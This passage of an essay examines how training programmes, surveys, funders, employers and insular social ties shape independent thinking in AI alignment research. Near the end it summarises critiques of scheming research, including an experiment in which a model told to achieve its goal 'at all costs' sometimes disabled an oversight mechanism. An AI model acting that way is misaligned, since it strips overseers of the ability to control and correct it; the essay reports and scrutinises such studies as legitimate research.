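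The overall score predicted mentors' choices moderately well. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, when one empirical applicant was ranked by at least one mentor and another by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But that figure includes many applicants whose low scores had kept them from reaching the mentors. Among applicants who did reach them, it was 68 percent.

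Predicting who would do well was harder. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts, though the accompanying text says it was always under 25 percent. The analysis included fewer than 70 fellows from each cohort. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with the later ratings. Coding skill may still matter, because fellows who got in with weak coding scores probably had other strengths, which would hide some of the benefit of coding among those admitted.

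Even predicting these ratings perfectly would not identify independent researchers. Mentors rated fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four ratings mostly rose and fell together, so mentors seem to have recorded a general impression. A fellow who spent the summer showing that the mentor's project was misguided might have made a bad impression and been rated poorly.

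The research taste test asked applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47 percent of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below them. Taste scores barely correlated with the overall score, so the test measured something different. It isn't clear whether that was good judgment or agreement with the people who wrote the marking scheme. Experienced researchers might not all do well on the test, given how little those in *TASTE* agreed with one another.

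References seem to have helped applicants get in more than they helped predict performance. Mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of the others (*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*). People with such referees have usually worked in the field already, so the letter itself may explain only part of the gap. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in the previous cohort, these references did not help predict mentors' ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account, though with only 59 fellows it could have missed a modest effect. A newcomer with an unusual background would probably still benefit from finding one insider to vouch for them, as seemed to be the case in PhD admissions.

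The unsigned report also includes a survey that asked alumni how MATS had helped them. In the results table, research or technical skill comes first, named by 32 people, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The report's summary contradicts this table by saying that connections and résumés dominate the list and that alumni named skill less often. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. If the table is right, the respondents valued what they had learned roughly as much as the approval they could show to others.

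MATS tells rejected applicants that the decision won't count against them next time and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. This is useful to know and easy to say. MATS could also tell them how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggested for grants, and whether the mentors doubted their ability or just wanted someone for a different project.

### A month with nothing to hand in

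The organisers of AFFINE thought that programmes which expect results within months push people into accepting someone else's account of the problem too early. They argued that a newcomer to an unsettled field can only promise quick, legible results by adopting an existing framework and doing normal science inside it. They also expected AI to take over well-specified research first, leaving people to find the right questions. So they held a month-long residential seminar on the hardest parts of alignment, where participants had no papers to write.

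Participants mostly taught one another, using an app to offer sessions on topics they could explain and to book sessions with others. Mentors gave talks and individual advice, but no one had to follow any one mentor's agenda. The mentors included Richard Ngo; Vanessa Kosoy, who had agreed to judge work from Refine; and Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five former participants.

The organisers told participants that they would not be judged on output or on how much they learned. The participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could do that instead, because, as the organisers put it, not judging on output is "simply not how the world works".

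The participants had good reason to doubt a promise not to judge them. They were spending a month with people who would still form opinions of them, and whose good opinion could later bring references, collaborators or jobs. The organisers also hoped to run a fellowship afterwards.

The organisers tried to solve this by stating the goal openly. They told participants that they were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or for anything they could make much progress on in a month, and that they only had to "look in the right type of direction". This probably relieved people who had been guessing at the goal. But somebody has to decide which directions are right, so it also gave participants a new standard to meet, as the advice to form an inside view had done for Nanda. Those who wanted to please the organisers could now do so by talking about foundations. Stating the goal this way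 also ruled out experimental work before anyone had looked at it.

The organisers believe they eventually got people thinking freely, but admit that "we can't measure that". They point to the number of whiteboards that participants filled and refilled. This shows that people were talking a lot, which is encouraging after a month with no compulsory work, but a group can fill whiteboards while agreeing about everything.

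Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 and on their long-term productivity at 8. A month later, they were still in touch with about seven people each. The organisers rightly warned against dwelling on these numbers. MATS fellows gave their programme 9.4, and all of Refine's participants said they would highly recommend it. One programme assigned mentors, another avoided specialists and a third asked for no results, yet participants strongly recommended all three. These ratings are good evidence that participants enjoyed themselves and felt they had learned something, but they can't show which design made anyone more independent.

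Some participants wanted to work on policy or public communication rather than become researchers. The organisers first saw this as a flaw but later decided it was a benefit, because these people found the seminar more useful than events about policy. That may well be true, but programmes can nearly always find some success if they choose their measures afterwards. Next time, the organisers want a clearer mission from the start, an opening curriculum on the hard problems, a contact mentor for each participant and fewer scheduled activities. Refine's founder also wished he had started with the hard problems.

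### A trial that could settle some of this

None of the three programmes had a control group, but MATS did ask fellows in one 2023 cohort what they might have done that summer without it. Half chose independent research and 41 percent chose working at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). For the second group, MATS probably meant more freedom to work on alignment. For some of the first, it may have meant giving up their own project for a mentor's. An average over both groups could hide large gains for some fellows and large losses for others.

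A fair test would start with applicants the programme would gladly admit but has no room for. Organisers could randomly assign them to three groups, all receiving the same stipend for the same period. The first group would also get an apprenticeship with a specialist mentor. The second would get the same amount of time with a generalist mentor and a group of peers, and would choose their own problems. The third would get only the stipend. Without the third group, nobody could tell whether a programme had helped or people had simply benefited from several months without another job.

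Before the draw, everyone would write down which problem they would work on if left alone, why, and what would change their mind. Assessors could later use this record to ask what had changed and whether the person could explain it. They would need it because someone who takes up their mentor's agenda may have been convinced by good arguments, and someone who keeps their original idea may just be stubborn. The assessors shouldn't know which group anyone had been in.

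Deference is easier to measure directly. Participants could rate a set of short research arguments, with a random half of them seeing the author's name. If the name raises the average rating from 5 to 7 among apprentices but only from 5 to 5.5 among people who received only money, the apprentices are relying more on reputation. Some reliance is reasonable, because good researchers write better arguments on average. A large effect would be more worrying for arguments that contain a deliberate mistake.

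When the programme ended, everybody would get three more months of pay with no conditions, and the researchers would record what each person chose to do. This design borrows from the puzzle experiments on rewards. The promise of no conditions would have to be real, because participants who suspected that the organisers would use those months to pick people for jobs would behave much as they did at AFFINE.

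Quality is the hardest outcome to judge, because rival schools would disagree about it. Two or three panels with different views could each score the work. The trial should report the highest score as well as the average, because an idea that one panel loves and the others dismiss may be worth more to the field than one that all of them find acceptable. The panels should score the work after one year and again after five, since the Howard Hughes investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead. The trial also has to follow people who leave the field, because omitting them has previously made it look as if failure improved rejected scientists.

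The number of people the trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose that 5 percent of people who got only the money would develop a substantial agenda of their own within five years, and that a programme doubled this to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial would need about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. That comes to about 430. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, which at 120 fellows each would not fill one group in a year. Refine had five people, too few to detect a doubling of the rate.

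A trial with a graded measure would need far fewer people. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the effect of an author's name takes about 63 people per group (2 × 7.85/0.5²), or about 190 across three groups. The trial would need somewhat more than that, because fellows who share a mentor tend to resemble one another and some people in the money-only group would join a different programme. Even so, MATS could run it with a fraction of the applicants it already turns away.

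A smaller trial would not have to turn anyone away. Where mentors are willing, MATS could randomly assign fellows either to choose their own project or to get one from their mentor, then compare what the two groups are working on two years later. The fellows who chose their own would probably publish less in the first summer, so the organisers should agree beforehand not to stop the trial for that reason.

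## Surveys and outside studies of the AI safety field

Alignment researchers can already say whether they think their field is too narrow, while a randomised trial of training programmes would take years. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other causes. It recruited people through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply.

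AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* explains that people first rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale, and later rated "I think the community believes X". The company could then compare researchers' opinions with what they believed their colleagues thought.

The researchers generally didn't think current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and tend to do, and least enthusiastic about theory.

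AE Studio, which promotes neglected approaches, takes these answers as support for them. It suspects that researchers prefer interpretability and evaluations because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious, but this is the company's own explanation of the ratings. The answers about coverage are better evidence of narrowness than the doubts that the field will succeed in time, which people may hold simply because the problem is hard. Still, a field can neglect an approach either because nobody has thought of it or because nobody will pay for it.

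### What researchers think their colleagues think

As a group, the researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues would find promising. This could have happened even if they knew nothing about one another. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers like interpretability, 40 don't, and each assumes everyone else agrees with them. Then 60 will predict that their colleagues like it and 40 will predict that they don't, so the predictions as a whole will match the opinions exactly.

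The respondents' mistakes about their colleagues are more informative. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought that alignment work was compatible with making AI more capable, and wrongly expected others to disagree. They were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they believed others were. If they had all assumed that everyone agreed with them, they couldn't have made these mistakes as a group. These opinions date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but they show that people in a small field can misjudge one another's views even when they talk often.

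A researcher could therefore keep quiet about a view that most colleagues share. AE Studio found no sign of this for research directions, such as a majority who liked theory but thought it was unpopular. If approval is narrowing the field's research, it has probably affected what people want to work on or who joins, not just what they are willing to say.

AE Studio's survey is probably better evidence about people seeking approval than about the people who give it. One reader abandoned the questionnaire because it was too long, and thought busy senior people would have done the same. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment sample had funding, about 75 percent had done the work for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of the sample was under 30, and only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. Of the 93 people who chose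 a charity, 63 picked AI Safety Camp or MATS, which both train newcomers.

In optional written answers, some researchers called the community small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leaders. Others worried that it rewarded good communication more than research progress. AE Studio had a language model summarise these answers and chose the highlights itself, so it is hard to tell how common the complaints were. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, also asked what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer told people to answer from their own inside view where possible, a sensible precaution against deference. Their answers varied widely, but the mistakes they named included insularity and too little independent thought.

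A survey could ask researchers more directly what they would study if they didn't need a funder's approval. In 2021 Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu put a similar question to scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, their programme for funding Covid research quickly. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, they reported that 78 percent would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. About 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

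These were mostly biomedical scientists with accepted methods, so funders also influence what people study outside pre-paradigmatic fields. The three founders already thought that ordinary funding was too restrictive, and it is easier to tell a sympathetic funder that you would do bolder work than to do it. A version of the survey for alignment researchers should ask them to name the project they would switch to. A funder could then offer some of them the money and see who switched.

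### What employers want

Newcomers also have to think about what will get them a job. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda, and had less demand for "Connectors", who create new agendas. In reply to a reader, MATS explained that most organisations begin with one Connector who has an agenda, and everyone else iterates. That is a reasonable way to run an organisation, but it leaves little room for an employee who thinks the founder's agenda is wrong.

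The organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. They trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a reference from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one person put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

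Someone who has watched a person work can vouch for effort that a list of publications doesn't show. But the trusted referees already work in the field, so a newcomer with an unusual idea first has to interest one of them. Interviewees also wanted mentors to give fellows a standard evaluation at the end of a programme, covering independence among other qualities. This would give the mentor's opinion even more weight.

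Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine execution. If they are right, newcomers are learning the work that is easiest to get hired for and likely to lose value soonest. However, organisations may like the idea of new agendas more than they like hiring someone whose agenda competes with theirs. A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report. MATS Research hadn't formally done so, but thought such predictions had been "directionally correct".

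MATS chose the organisations, and one person conducted and analysed all the interviews. The results are his impressions rather than a count of answers. MATS also benefits if employers value references from its mentors, although the employers' explanation for relying on these references is convincing.

### Who pays and who can object

Newcomers who want to pursue their own agenda instead of joining an employer's usually need a funder. In a reply to AE Studio's survey, someone writing for MATS said that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how few funders there are. US federal agencies have had little interest in alignment, so most safety organisations depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, many of them linked to effective altruism. One of these donors,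 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. It also helps fund MATS and is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.

A made-up example shows why the number of independent funders matters. Suppose five funders each have a 20 percent chance of backing a good but unorthodox proposal and a 5 percent chance of backing a bad one. If they decide independently, at least one of them will back a good proposal 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) and a bad one 23 percent of the time. If all five follow the same adviser, the chances fall to 20 and 5 percent. Relying on one adviser saves money on bad ideas but leaves four out of five good ones unfunded. If bad ideas can be discovered by trying them cheaply, the field would probably do better with funders who decide independently.

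Social ties make the funders' and employers' decisions even less independent. Transformer reports that safety researchers often live with, date and befriend people who work at the same few organisations, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some staff at METR, which tests advanced AI models, came from AI companies and from groups that fund or recruit for the field. Anyone who publicly criticises an agenda may be criticising the work of a housemate or a future referee.

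People in the field defend these ties because they save time. Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that when choosing people for his team, it was "just so much easier" to consider someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Both points are fair, and a slow journal wouldn't necessarily give unorthodox work a better hearing. But people who rely on a trusted circle save time by not looking closely at strangers, so they tend to overlook newcomers with unusual ideas.

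It is harder to say which agendas owe their popularity to this circle. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (Olah's subject) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers may also have taken up the subject because Olah and others got interesting results. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was scaling back some of its work on the subject, so a large laboratory could still move away from a popular agenda.

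### When a company has to approve the paper

Researchers at AI companies may need approval again after they finish the work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts, in what he called an "enormous apparatus". Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people would start, because nobody wanted to spend months on something they couldn't publish. A former researcher also said that OpenAI demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

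If researchers drop a project because they expect the company to block it, outsiders have no rejected paper to count. The researchers may still be formally free, because no manager told them what to study, but they have lost some independence. This testimony concerns one company, and the employee spoke anonymously because he feared retaliation. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure but thought that was probably harder now.

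Some people inside the AI companies also see a need for researchers outside them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used his newsletter, Import AI (2026), to welcome a new alignment organisation, Sequent. He thought it could develop better techniques while staying independent enough to raise the alarm if the leading companies did something dangerous. Sequent says that "we might need to yell". A non-profit can do that more freely than a company's employees can, as long as its funders aren't too close to the companies it would be criticising.

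### How much an expert's approval is worth

Funders, employers and mentors rely on experienced people to recognise good research. In the *TASTE* exercise, safety researchers who scored proposals alone agreed about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues then made a test for AI models from the clearest judgments. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

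The 77 percent applies only to unusually clear cases. About one in twenty comparisons between proposals written for the same question met the conditions for confidence and difference in scores. A newcomer who asks a researcher to choose between two decent projects would probably get a much less reliable answer.

Judges can be right more often than they agree, though. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two judges each identify it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 77 percent of the time, each is right about 87 percent of the time. Even at 53 percent agreement, each could be right 62 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven such judges would be right about 80 percent of the time. So asking many people can be worthwhile even if they agree only slightly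 more often than chance.

Agreement between experts is evidence of good judgment only if their mistakes are independent. Two researchers who learned from the same mentor could agree on every pair they compared and be wrong about half of them. As a field became more insular, its experts might agree more often, and outsiders could easily mistake this for a sign that they were judging research better.

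The researchers also had little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, according to one LessWrong reader's calculation. Another reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models couldn't. A member of the team accepted that Baig and colleagues had compared the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

Fable 5's mistakes suggest that any judge can overrate a proposal because it closely answers the question asked. According to Baig and colleagues, it chose the experts' favourite in 69 percent of the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions. It averaged 60 percent overall, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. The team found that models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question, despite instructions not to. A mentor who has suggested a question could likewise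 prefer a neat answer to a proposal that replaces the question with a better one.

In the LessWrong discussion of Baig and colleagues, a member of the team expected models to get much better at judging research where experiments can settle which idea is right, because developers can use the results to improve the models. It was unclear whether this skill would carry over to questions that experiments can't settle. Experts' approval is probably also worth more on questions that experiments can settle, as Nanda's rule about whom to trust implies.

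*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives reason to doubt that other people's lack of interest in an idea is a good sign. Six AI models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from research available in 2025, and the benchmark scores them by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that most of those ideas were unpopular because they were weak.

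But reviewers may also mark ideas down for being unfamiliar, as they seem to do in grant competitions. Measuring taste by how closely ideas resemble the next year's papers has the same problem. Du Toit's work on continental drift would have scored badly on this measure in 1930, because most geologists were publishing something else.

### Conviction inside a circle

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community from outside the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer could learn from the forum what matters, find a job through the advisers and then win a prize for working on it. This would feel like encouragement from several directions, even if the same ideas lay behind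 all of it.

Navaie reads the study by Ahmed's team as a warning about intellectual monoculture in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. He proposes that researchers should have to share their materials publicly and disclose attempts to break their claims, so that outsiders can challenge them. This would help critics who have nothing to lose more than it would help a newcomer who has found a mistake in a likely employer's paper. Ahmed's team studied only this community in depth and not, for example, researchers who work on AI's present-day harms, so the study can't show that AI safety is more insular than neighbouring fields.

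Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute made a more pointed criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Ape language researchers collected such striking moments without checking how often they would happen by chance. Many of the researchers had raised the animals themselves and badly wanted them to succeed.

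Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then showed it that its developers wanted something else, and the model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions, clearer theories, fewer anecdotes and less language that assumes the models have human-like intentions. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they say that a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, which creates a risk of groupthink. They take the danger of scheming seriously and give that as their reason for wanting better evidence.

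Their criticism concerned the methods of 2025, and some researchers have since used stronger ones. Højmark and colleagues, for example, compared two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about its grader, which is the sort of control the critics wanted. The comparison with ape research also relies on hindsight, because we already know how that research ended. Hinton's students were also a tight-knit group with an astonishing hypothesis, and theirs turned out to be right.

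David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until recently. Someone who worried about it alone would have needed a great deal of conviction to spend a career on it, much more than someone whose friends, employer and funder all shared the worry. The community therefore kept people working on a problem that most experts dismissed, and many of those experts now take it seriously.

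The same people also came to decide which approaches to the problem seemed sensible. Members who think the main agendas are mistaken have to disagree with the friends who stood by them when outsiders laughed, and can't expect much help from outsiders who still doubt the whole subject. Members can also easily overestimate their independence, because they can hold an opinion that most of the world finds strange and still agree with everyone they spend time with.

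Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." These researchers had found the company that Ashby lacked for twenty years, but they had stopped looking for critics.

Herb Terrace, who exposed a flaw in ape language research, was one of the researchers himself. He had hoped to take his chimp, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. But he recorded every session, and after many hours of watching the videos he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. When he published this, funders abandoned the whole field. An alignment researcher who made a similar discovery would have to consider how it might affect their friends' grants as well as their own.
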